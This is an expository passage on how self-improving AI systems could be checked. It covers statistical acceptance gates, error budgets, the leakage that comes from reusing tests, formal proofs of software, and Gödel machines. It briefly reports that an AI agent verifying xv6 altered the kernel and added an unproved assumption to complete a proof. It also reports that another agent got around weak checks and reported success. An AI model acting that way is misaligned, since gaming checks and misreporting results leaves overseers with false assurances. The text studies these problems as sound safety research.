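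The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two error rates, the middle part measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.02 is the gain. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks. Detecting an improvement from 70 to 70.2 per cent would take about 800,000 tasks per version. The tasks must also be independent, because twenty rewordings of one question give little more evidence than the question itself.

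Testers need far fewer runs if they give both versions the same tasks. Suppose 5 per cent of the tasks are solved only by the new version and 3 per cent only by the old one. On the remaining 92 per cent, both succeed or both fail, so these tasks do not favour either version. About 1,600 tasks are then enough, which takes 3,200 runs instead of 16,000. The method saves work only if the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, as a program and its slightly modified successor usually do. Their similarity reduces the effect of luck on this comparison, although it also means they can share mistakes when testers use one to check the other.

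### The luckiest of many candidates

A machine that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose 100 candidates each have a 50 per cent chance of solving any task. On a test of 500 tasks, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will be about 2.5 standard deviations above 50 per cent, so the winner will appear about 5.6 points better than it is.

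Arbon's machine would face an extreme form of this problem. If it generates every possible program, many will contain the answers to any fixed test and be useless for anything else. If the machine had to choose one test before generating the programs, it could not use that test to identify the better versions, however difficult the test was.

Picking the highest score can still help when the candidates' true success rates differ. If those rates typically vary by 1 point, in addition to the 2.2 points of luck, the winner will appear about 6 points better than the average candidate, but its true success rate will be only about 1 point higher on average. Testers can estimate the real improvement by testing the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

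Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* with a program that learns to recognise 100 kinds of object in photographs. In each of two rounds, they trained three candidates from the current version and picked the one that did best on a development set. They then compared it with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of photographs.

The first winner gained 11.7 points on the development set and 11.9 on the new photographs. It was right in 3,941 cases where the current version was wrong, and wrong in 954 where the current version was right, so the gate accepted it. The second winner gained 0.43 points on the development set, but the corresponding counts on the new photographs were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. On a final set of 12,804 photographs, this candidate was 0.04 points ahead of its predecessor, so rejecting it lost almost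 no accuracy.

Comparing the versions on 25,000 photographs took about half a minute of computing, while training the three candidates took about 70 minutes. This is some evidence against Arbon's view that slow and costly testing would hold machines back, although people had already labelled the photographs.

### Using the same test again

New tasks may be expensive, so developers often reuse an old test and keep its questions secret. But each result reveals something about the questions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the hidden test is one task picked at random from a hundred, and each of a hundred candidates can do only one of those tasks, each a different one. Each candidate starts with a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the first 50 fail, the next has a 2 per cent chance, and a machine that submits all hundred is certain to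 get one accepted.

A test that returns a score reveals much more. Suppose it has 500 yes-or-no questions. Without understanding the questions, a machine can find every answer in 501 submissions by submitting any set of answers, then changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder mechanism* to protect the rankings in machine-learning competitions. It announces a new best score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point, changing one answer out of 500 would reveal nothing, because it moves the score by only 0.2 points. The mechanism can also announce at most 100 improvements, however many submissions it receives, which greatly reduces the ways earlier results can guide later submissions. The announced best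 score can therefore stay accurate after a very large number of attempts. But the test must be large enough that luck seldom moves a score by a whole step, and the mechanism may miss improvements smaller than a step.

Fresh tests avoid the problem completely. A large pool of tasks can come close if the gate draws a new random sample after each candidate is final, as Wu and colleagues did. The same photograph may then appear in several tests. The results are valid for the pool, but successive candidates could still become better at the photographs in the pool than at photographs in general.

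### Error budgets and statistical Gödel machines

Mistakes add up even when every test is fresh. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a useless proposal, the tests will accept about five out of a hundred useless proposals. An *error budget* sets a limit on the total risk of false acceptance and divides it among the tests.

Wu and colleagues use such a budget in what they call a statistical Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine is a design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with test results. If the total budget is δ, the kth test may falsely accept with a probability of at most δ/[k(k + 1)]. With a budget of 5 per cent, the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 per cent, and each test uses up its share even if the proposal is rejected. The shares never add up to more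 than 5 per cent, so the chance that the machine ever accepts a version that is not an improvement is also at most 5 per cent.

An ordinary test becomes unreliable if testers continue it until the new version is ahead, as they are often tempted to do. Wu and colleagues describe a method that allows this, which works like betting. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes half her money on the new version before each task. If only the new version solves the task, she wins an amount equal to her stake. If only the old version does, she loses the stake. Otherwise her money stays the same. If the new version is no better, her money will not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The gate can therefore check the total after every task and accept the new version as soon as the total reaches £40, which takes ten wins if there are no losses.

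The budget makes later tests more demanding, but the number of tasks rises slowly. For a true gain μ, a permitted chance α of false acceptance and a permitted chance β of false rejection, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test is large enough if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With a gain of 2 points and β at 20 per cent, this formula gives about 51,000 shared tasks for the first proposal, 82,000 for the tenth and 144,000 for the thousandth. These numbers are much higher than the earlier 1,600, partly because the formula does not account for how rarely the versions disagree.

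If the tests cannot become more informative, however, the machine will eventually stop improving. Suppose no possible test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good version as for a useless one. A test that accepts useless versions with probability α then accepts good ones with probability at most 1,000α. Since all the values of α add up to at most 5 per cent, the machine will accept at most 50 good versions on average over its lifetime. Wu and colleagues prove a general form of this result. The ceiling applies only to a machine that requires a lifetime guarantee and cannot collect more evidence for later decisions, and the result does not show that the ceiling is near the human level.

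### Lu's conditions for accepting a successor

Lu combines an error budget with fresh, shared tests and adds an allowance for the difference between the test and real use. Before each test, the gate must fix the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the number of tasks, m. It must also fix the gain it requires, τ, its permitted chance of error, δ, and the allowance, b. The allowance is the most by which the average gain on such tests could exceed the gain in real use. The tasks must be new and independent, and the difference between the two versions' scores on each must lie between −1 and 1. The gate accepts only if the average difference is greater than

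τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

The last term allows for luck and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose there are 16 tasks, none is tied, τ and b are zero, and δ is 5 per cent. The new version must then win at least 13 tasks. An equally good version would do so about 1 per cent of the time, so the rule is stricter than δ requires.

The allowance b does not shrink with more tasks. If a test may exaggerate gains by up to 3 points, a version that gains 2 points on it should not pass, however many tasks it completes. Without the allowance, more testing would strengthen the statistical support for a mistaken result. The test cannot be used to set b, because that requires knowing how well its score matches what people want. Lu's rule therefore accounts for luck but does not solve the validation problem.

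### What imperfect gates achieve

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on AI systems that revise their own instructions, memory and procedures without changing the underlying language model. They used two language models and three sets of tasks, two of reading questions and one of programming problems. Each system had 30 chances to change itself, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The gates had 200 examples to work with, and another 300 served as a held-out test. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, the results were:

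| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Proposed improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 23.6 | 46% | 51% |
| Limits errors in each round | 22.4 | 1% | 8% |
| Lifetime error budget, first version | 2.8 | 0% | less than 1% |
| Lifetime error budget, second version | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Limits the share of bad updates | 24.8 | 3% | 14% |

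The gate that accepted any higher score was wrong almost half the time, but its systems still improved almost as much as the best ones. They improved quickly at first, then lost some of their gains. The two lifetime budgets, both based on the method of Wu and colleagues, accepted only three updates in all the experiments because 200 examples seldom gave enough evidence. The most successful gate rejected about six of every seven improvements proposed.

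Gao and colleagues designed that gate themselves. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that do serious harm, rather than trying to avoid every mistake. In these experiments the guarantee was weak, because it allowed up to 30 per cent of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the examples, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to calculate how large that correction should be. The held-out test had only 300 examples, so some small improvements will have looked like losses, and the percentages in the table are approximate.

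One of Wu and colleagues' simulations also supports this. A program searched for good settings for a numerical method, starting with settings that solved 47.2 per cent of its problems. With a gate that compared versions on only eight problems, the program accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs, but still reached an average of 75.8 per cent. With a statistical gate, it made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs and reached 77.7 per cent, but needed almost nine times as much testing.

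### The arithmetic of an imperfect gate

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a machine can progress despite such mistakes. Suppose a share p of the proposed changes would each improve the machine by g, and the rest would each harm it by l. The gate accepts good changes with probability s and harmful ones with probability f. The average change per proposal is then

psg − (1 − p)fl.

Suppose 5 per cent of the proposals are good and the rest are harmful, the gate accepts 80 per cent of the good ones, and g and l both equal 1. If the gate also accepts 2 per cent of the harmful changes, the machine gains an average of 0.040 per proposal from good changes and loses 0.019 from harmful ones, for a net improvement of 0.021. Almost a third of the changes it accepts are harmful. If the gate accepts 5 per cent of the harmful changes, the loss rises to 0.0475, and the machine gets worse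 on average.

The machine improves as long as f is less than psg/[(1 − p)l]. This limit is about 4.2 per cent in the example, but it falls to about 0.8 per cent if only 1 per cent of the proposals are good. A gate that was good enough at first may therefore become too weak as the easy improvements run out. The limit also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, 65 per cent of the updates that the simplest gate accepted were not improvements, but the system still gained 8 points because the good updates helped more than the bad ones hurt.

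A stricter gate need not require much more testing per proposal. Reducing the chance of accepting a useless change from 5 to 0.8 per cent, while still accepting 80 per cent of improvements of a given size, takes about 70 per cent more tasks. The number of proposals matters more. When one in 20 is good, this gate has to test an average of 25 proposals for each improvement it accepts. When one in 10,000 is good, it has to test 12,500, and each test must be longer. If the improvements also become smaller, the number of tasks rises with the square of the reduction, so improvements half as large need four times as many tasks. Progress could become very slow or expensive, but in the model there is no level of intelligence at which progress must stop.

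The model leaves out rollback, which means returning to an earlier version when a change turns out badly. The machine that accepted 5 per cent of harmful changes would improve by about 0.016 per proposal, instead of getting worse, if later tests found and reversed half of the harmful changes it accepted. But rollback cannot undo harm outside the machine, and an average does not show the risk of a single change too damaging for later improvements to make up for.

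The gate's mistakes are also unrelated to one another in the model. In practice, a gate that misses one kind of fault will probably miss it again, so many harmful changes of that kind could get through. If the machine learns from what the gate accepts, it may start to propose such changes more often, and f will rise even though nobody has altered the gate.

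## Proving a new version correct

Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so even a long run of successes leaves some chance of failure. A mathematical proof can cover every input. A gate that accepted a new version only with a proof of improvement would need no error budget, as long as the proof was about what people wanted.

### The proof of a short loop

Suppose the delivery firm packs a parcels into crates that hold b parcels each. A program works out how many crates the firm can fill, q, and how many parcels are left over, r:

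1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. While r ≥ b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Return q and r.

The *precondition*, which must hold before the program starts, is that a and b are whole numbers with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1. The *postcondition*, which must hold when it finishes, is that a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b. To get from one to the other, the proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. A suitable invariant here is that a = qb + r and r ≥ 0.

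The invariant holds at the start, because a = 0 × b + a. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because (q + 1)b + (r − b) = qb + r = a, and r − b cannot be negative when r ≥ b. When the loop ends, r < b, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. The loop must end, because each pass lowers r by at least 1 and r never falls below 0.

These few lines cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. They also show why the precondition matters, because the loop would run for ever if b were 0. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this way of reasoning in the late 1960s, and software called a proof assistant can now check every step.

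Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because somebody only had to find an invariant for this one loop. Nobody has a method that finds a suitable invariant for every loop, and nobody has found such an invariant for the program that halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1. But checking a finished proof is mechanical, so a gate that requires one is sound for whatever property people have chosen to prove.

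### seL4 and CompCert

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and decides what other programs may do, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel from Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 the group published a proof covering 7,500 of the lines of C. It shows that the code always behaves as an abstract formal description of the kernel allows, and therefore that the kernel never crashes. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and much new research.

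*seL4*, the developers' report on the proof, states that they assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that removed some of these assumptions. One shows that the compiled kernel does what the C code requires, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

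Another way to deal with the compiler is to prove it correct. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. If CompCert succeeds in translating a program, and the program avoids the behaviours that the C standard leaves undefined, then the translated program does only what the original allows. The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert will succeed, so a compiler that refused every program would also satisfy it. Leroy (2011) reports in *Verifying a compiler* that the work took 50,000 lines of proof and four person-years. CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for four processor families.

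Yang and colleagues included CompCert in the compiler tests described earlier. Csmith had found mistranslations in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time. The seL4 project cites this result as evidence that such proofs work, but it still tests its own kernel, partly because some of the code lies outside the proof.

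### Proofs about a changed program

A self-improving machine would need a new proof for every version. Several methods make this easier by using what people already know about the old version or by leaving the hard work to whoever proposes the change.

The most direct method is to prove that two versions always give the same output. Suppose the firm replaces its crate-counting loop with long division, which is much faster when a is large. The postcondition allows only one answer. If q, r and q′, r′ both meet it, then qb + r = q′b + r′, so (q − q′)b = r′ − r. Both remainders lie between 0 and b − 1, so r′ − r is strictly between −b and b. The only multiple of b in that range is 0, so q = q′ and r = r′. A proof that the new program meets the postcondition is therefore also a proof that it agrees with the old one on every input. This rules out all regressions in the output, which no number of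 regression tests could do. It also rules out any better answer, so the new version can improve only in speed or memory use.

*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, applies this idea to compilers. A separate checker tries to prove that each translation matches its original, so nobody has to prove the compiler correct for every program. If the check fails, the translation isn't used. The checker doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so people can change the compiler without redoing a proof. The seL4 developers used this method for their compiled kernel. In 2021 Nuno Lopes and colleagues reported that their translation validator, Alive2, had found 47 new bugs in LLVM, which Csmith had already tested heavily. Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of passes, so it can miss some errors.

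With *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996, a program's author supplies a proof that it obeys the receiver's rules, such as never reading another program's memory. The receiver runs a small checker on the program and the proof, and doesn't need to trust the author. If somebody tampers with the program, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules. The proof certifies the whole program instead of a single answer. An old version of a machine could therefore approve a successor that it wasn't intelligent enough to write, contrary to Arbon's second premise, provided that somebody had written the rules in a formal language.

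People can also repair an old proof after a program changes. Suppose a programmer adds a step to the crate program that removes ten crates' worth of parcels at once while r ≥ 10b. The proof needs one new line, (q + 10)b + (r − 10b) = qb + r, and the rest stays much the same. In a large system, a small edit may break thousands of proof steps. Until recently, people had to repair them by hand, which made verified software expensive to change.

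### Proofs written by AI

Language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a proof assistant rejects every invalid step and a model can keep trying until a proof passes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on a large share of them. The models had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification, usually with five attempts per task. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to the author. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025.

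Some benchmarks also require the model to write the specification, starting from a description in English. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 such tasks in Lean. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, presented another 161, and the best methods they tried solved one. A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the CLEVER problems to agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Together with the vericoding results, theirs show how quickly scores on these problems rose:

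| Date | What the AI had to write | CLEVER problems solved, out of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | specification, program and proof | 1 |
| September 2025 | program and proof | 13 |
| May 2026 | program and proof | 105 |
| May 2026 | specification, program and proof | 59 |

The test conditions differed. The first test allowed ten minutes per problem, the second counted a problem as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and the agents in the last two could work at length with Lean's own tools. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

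AI systems have also proved theorems about real software. Zhang et al. (2026) trained a fairly small model that proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, compared with 27 per cent for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6 per cent on an seL4 benchmark for a language model combined with automatic proof tools. In both cases people had already divided the seL4 proof into separate theorems, so the models did not have to plan it.

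For *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She guided the work but wrote none of the proof code. The model used a similar stage's proof as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. In her essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), she recalls watching the agent work that February. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues describe agents that wrote thousands of lines of machine-checked code and helped move and reorganise existing proofs.

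Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the largest of these projects, which they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They verified xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel that was not designed with proofs in mind. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rental of some computers. AI agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of proof in Rocq, the proof assistant (then called Coq) that Leroy used for CompCert. Building seL4, a kernel of about the same size, took far more effort: 25 person-years. The comparison is rough because that figure includes designing the kernel and inventing many of the methods, and the two projects did not prove the same properties.

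The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One appeared only if one program deleted a file and another program created a file at exactly the wrong moment. Another bug had gone unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator (software that imitates the processor), which started in a different mode from the one the processor's specification requires.

Repairing the proof became easier too. The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so almost any edit to the kernel moves some of them and breaks many steps of the proof. The agents updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6. Of the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the median took 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the edit changed what one part of the kernel was supposed to do, so the specification had to change as well.

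The agents still needed a lot of help with design. The two researchers typed about 160,000 words of instructions. They found the agents bad at choosing abstractions, and had to make them describe the file system as files and directories instead of individual blocks on the disk. One agent tried to prove a statement that was false because of a bug in xv6. It did not notice the bug, and instead altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption to complete the proof.

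### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about software depends on assumptions about what surrounds it. The proof of the crate program assumes ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, while a variable in a computer usually has a largest value. This limit doesn't affect the crate program, because q and r never exceed a. But in 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that the standard method for searching a sorted list in the Java language failed on lists of more than about a billion items. The method added two positions in the list, and their sum could be too large for the variable. Jon Bentley had published a proof of essentially the same method, but it did not account for the limit.

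Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated how much such assumptions matter. They examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The systems' developers had proved the central protocols correct. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could cause the tools to approve incorrect programs. The other two bugs were in the specifications. One server crashed when a request arrived in pieces, because its code relied on a single network read returning the whole request.

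Fonseca and colleagues also looked for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although even mature unverified systems have many such bugs. Nearly all the bugs they did find came from a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern matches what Csmith found in CompCert. Researchers are still working on the edges of seL4, too. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) discusses two places where they need to state the kernel's guarantees more clearly: how it prevents programs from learning secrets through timing, and how it interacts with the programs that run on it.

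In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that such gaps can never close completely. He said that a proof is about a program as a mathematical object, while users depend on a physical machine, and only observation can show how a machine behaves. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that he had misrepresented their field. Jon Barwise replied, more usefully, that the same gap exists whenever people apply mathematics to the physical world. Engineers still use calculations to design bridges, even though the calculations can't guarantee that the steel is sound.

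Fetzer was right about the gap, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich show what people can do about it. Their proof relied on a formal description of the processor, in which they found a bug. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the whole computer with an emulator, a simulated chip and a real circuit board. The tests found 35 discrepancies, some of them mistakes in parts of the model that xv6 does not use. These tests have the usual limits of testing, but they concern the hardware, so the results remain useful for every later version of the software.

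Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised an older objection in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are too long and dull, and real programs change too often for anyone to keep up. Leslie Lamport answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, regardless of how many people accept it.

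Proof assistants have largely removed the difficulty of reading long proofs, and agents that can repair a proof in half an hour have weakened the objection about change. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 project, including the roughly one fifth generated by other tools. But somebody has to read the main theorem, whose meaning depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions as well as the description of the processor. De Millo and his colleagues still have a point about those definitions, because only people who read and discuss them can tell whether they describe the right thing.

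### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

AI has so far helped much more with proving statements than with choosing the right statements to prove. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that a theorem about recovery after a power failure was worthless. It assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of whatever was on the disk when the power failed. The proof was valid, so Rocq accepted it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

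Their main theorem also allows the system to print nothing. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem guarantees only that anything the system prints will be that text or one of a few permitted error messages. The researchers checked for this problem by running xv6 and looking at the screen.

Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications were wrong, although people had written them with care. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 cases the mistake was in the use of Lean, most often writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The specification of the crate program, for example, should require that if b is at least 1, then a = qb + r. If it instead required that b is at least 1 *and* a = qb + r, no program could meet it, because the requirement would be false whenever b was 0.

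A specification that is too weak is more dangerous for a gate. Suppose the crate program's postcondition omitted r < b. A program that fills no crates and returns q = 0 and r = a would then meet it on every input, and the proof would be valid. In the CLEVER tests, the agent based on Claude proved programs correct against 34 flawed specifications or problem definitions. Writing proofs therefore revealed only about half of the errors.

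Comparing two specifications worked better. The agents wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof failed, they looked for the reason, and they found most of the errors this way. An earlier check, which tested the references on particular examples, had flagged only 18. But the comparison has the same weakness as voting among programs. In a few cases the proof succeeded because both specifications contained the same mistake, and in two others because no program could have met either specification.

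For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, and no proof can show which one the writer intended. Sosso and colleagues also counted the results accepting any reasonable reading and leaving out four problems that were impossible for other reasons (one depended on whether the halving-and-tripling program always stops). By that count, the agent based on Claude succeeded on 151 of 157. The agents judged which readings were reasonable, but the researchers inspected the best agent's judgments. For programs this small, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle.

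Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were bad translations from other languages. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote verified security software. The automatic prover could not detect some of the defects, which people found by reviewing the specifications, running cases with known answers, and checking that the software worked with other programs. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

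### A specification for "more capable"

Some improvements are easy to specify, such as giving the same outputs as the old version in half the time. A specification can also require that the new version lose no abilities on tasks whose answers a program can check. Let V(x, y) be 1 if y is a correct answer to task x, and 0 otherwise. Then for every x, if V(x, old(x)) = 1, V(x, new(x)) must also be 1.

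A machine can meet this requirement without understanding its new method. It tries the new method for a fixed time and checks the answer with V. If the answer is wrong or missing, it runs the old version and returns its answer instead. The combined program can solve every task that the old version could, and the proof takes about two lines. One task that only the new method solves is enough to show an improvement. Some tasks take longer because the machine has to run both methods, so a strict deadline could undo the guarantee.

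This works for factoring large numbers and for sudoku, but not for medical advice or research strategy, because nobody can write V for those. A specification could instead require a higher average score, but proving that the new version meets this requirement would take a mathematical description of the tasks people will bring and of what makes each answer good.

Even with a good specification, proving anything about the abilities of current AI systems is hard. Those abilities come from a neural network's trained numbers, which no programmer chose for a reason that could serve as an invariant. But a network is still a definite calculation. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sum is 2x − 3y + 1, and x and y are each between 0 and 1. Then the sum is between −2 and 3, so the output is between 0 and 3.

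A checker can carry such ranges through a network layer by layer, and so cover infinitely many inputs at once, but it loses information in the process. Suppose two units both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges only show that it is between −1 and 1. Anything the checker proves is still true, but it may be unable to prove some true claims.

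A more exact method considers the cases where each unit is on or off separately. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid checking most of them, and proved several properties of experimental networks of that size designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Researchers can now verify much larger networks, but they usually prove something narrow, such as that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter its label. This doesn't prove that the label is correct, so a network that labels a cat as a dog can pass the test if it gives the same label after every tiny change.

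It may be more practical to prove something about the software around the network. The xv6 theorem guarantees that no program that the kernel runs can corrupt the kernel's memory. A developer could run a new AI system behind a similar barrier without proving anything about the network itself. The barrier would work equally well for a version that was worse than its predecessor, so the developer would still need tests to choose between them.

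## When the checker is part of what changes

A machine that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite its gate. A mistake there does more harm than most others, because every later change must pass the new gate. In the earlier model of an imperfect gate, a machine would go from improving to getting worse if it replaced a gate that accepts 2 per cent of the harmful changes with one that accepts 5 per cent. Developers can avoid this risk by never letting the machine alter the gate, but then the machine can't improve a slow or clumsy gate.

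### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) introduced the Gödel machine, which Wu and colleagues later adapted. The machine may rewrite any of its own code, including its gate, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and may be quite poor at it. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for proofs that some rewrite would help. The proofs start from axioms that people have written in a formal language and stored in the machine:

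- The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- The environment axioms describe how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as loose as a set of possible probability distributions.
- The reward and utility axioms define the goal, usually the highest expected total of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. They also give the cost of computation.
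- The initial-state axioms describe the machine's own starting code, including the proof searcher.

There are also the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. A machine can contain a full description of itself without a vicious circle, just as a program can print its own code.

The proof searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by choosing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what the machine has observed in its own memory. They therefore cannot write an invalid step. A proof technique also proposes a rewrite. The machine carries it out once the proof ends with the *target theorem*, which has the form

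u(rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not rewrite at t₁, and continue searching),

where u is the expected utility. The theorem names a future time because checking the proof takes time. The machine makes sure that t₁ has not yet passed, waits until then, and runs the rewrite.

Suppose the delivery firm's planner runs on such a machine, and a rewrite would take 20,000 steps to carry out but save 500 steps on every list of addresses. After 40 lists, it would have saved as many steps as it took. If the axioms imply that at least 100 more lists will arrive and that spare steps are valuable, there may be a short proof that the rewrite helps. The machine only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either one exactly.

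Schmidhuber prefers proofs to tests because the value of a behavior can depend on the machine's whole life. A full test would take that whole life, so the machine could test only one version. A proof might settle the question in seconds. This would answer Arbon's complaint that testing is slow, if the machine could find the proof.

### How much the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another one. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the alternative to rewriting is to keep searching, and the value of searching includes any better rewrite found later. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement that would remove the chance of a larger one.

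But the machine does not necessarily find the best possible program, because the result is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the way the machine searches. If the axioms about the environment are false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite.

The same reasoning covers changes to the gate. The machine can replace its proof searcher if it proves that its whole future, including all later rewrites, will be better as a result. It can also replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. It therefore can't adopt a function just because it would give enormous rewards. The original function may still be a bad proxy, though. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from endlessly repeating one simple action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that would be an improvement according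 to its utility function.

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine, although Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published work towards one in 2011. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems people should add as axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove them from scratch. Proving them from scratch is difficult because his initial searcher gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of its time. With 64 possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions gets about one part in 10¹⁸ of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take around 10²¹ steps, or more than 30 years at a trillion steps per second. Each further instruction multiplies the search time by 64.

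Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but the factor can be enormous. He hopes the machine will find a proof that lets it speed up its own search, though it still has to find the first such proof with the slow searcher. Somebody would also have to write axioms for the roads, the customers and everything else that affects the rewards. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine avoids both difficulties by using tests instead of proofs.

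### Improvements that a proof-based gate misses

A gate that requires proofs must reject some real improvements, even with unlimited time. Moser and colleagues explain this by comparing the changes such a gate can accept with the changes that are improvements.

A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members, perhaps for ever, so that each one eventually appears. The changes that a fixed proof-based gate can accept form such a set, because a program can run the gate on every combination of old version, new version and possible proof, and print the old and new versions each time the gate accepts.

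The true improvements do not form such a set, even for the simple score used in Theorem 1, where a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on the input 0 and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose a program could list all the true improvements. We could then solve the halting problem for any program A:

1. Write an old version p that runs A and then prints 1. Let the new version q simply print 1.
2. If A stops, p already scores 1, so q is not an improvement. If A never stops, p scores 0, so q is an improvement and the pair will appear in the list.
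3. Run A and the listing program at the same time. Either A will stop or the pair will appear, so we eventually learn which case is true.

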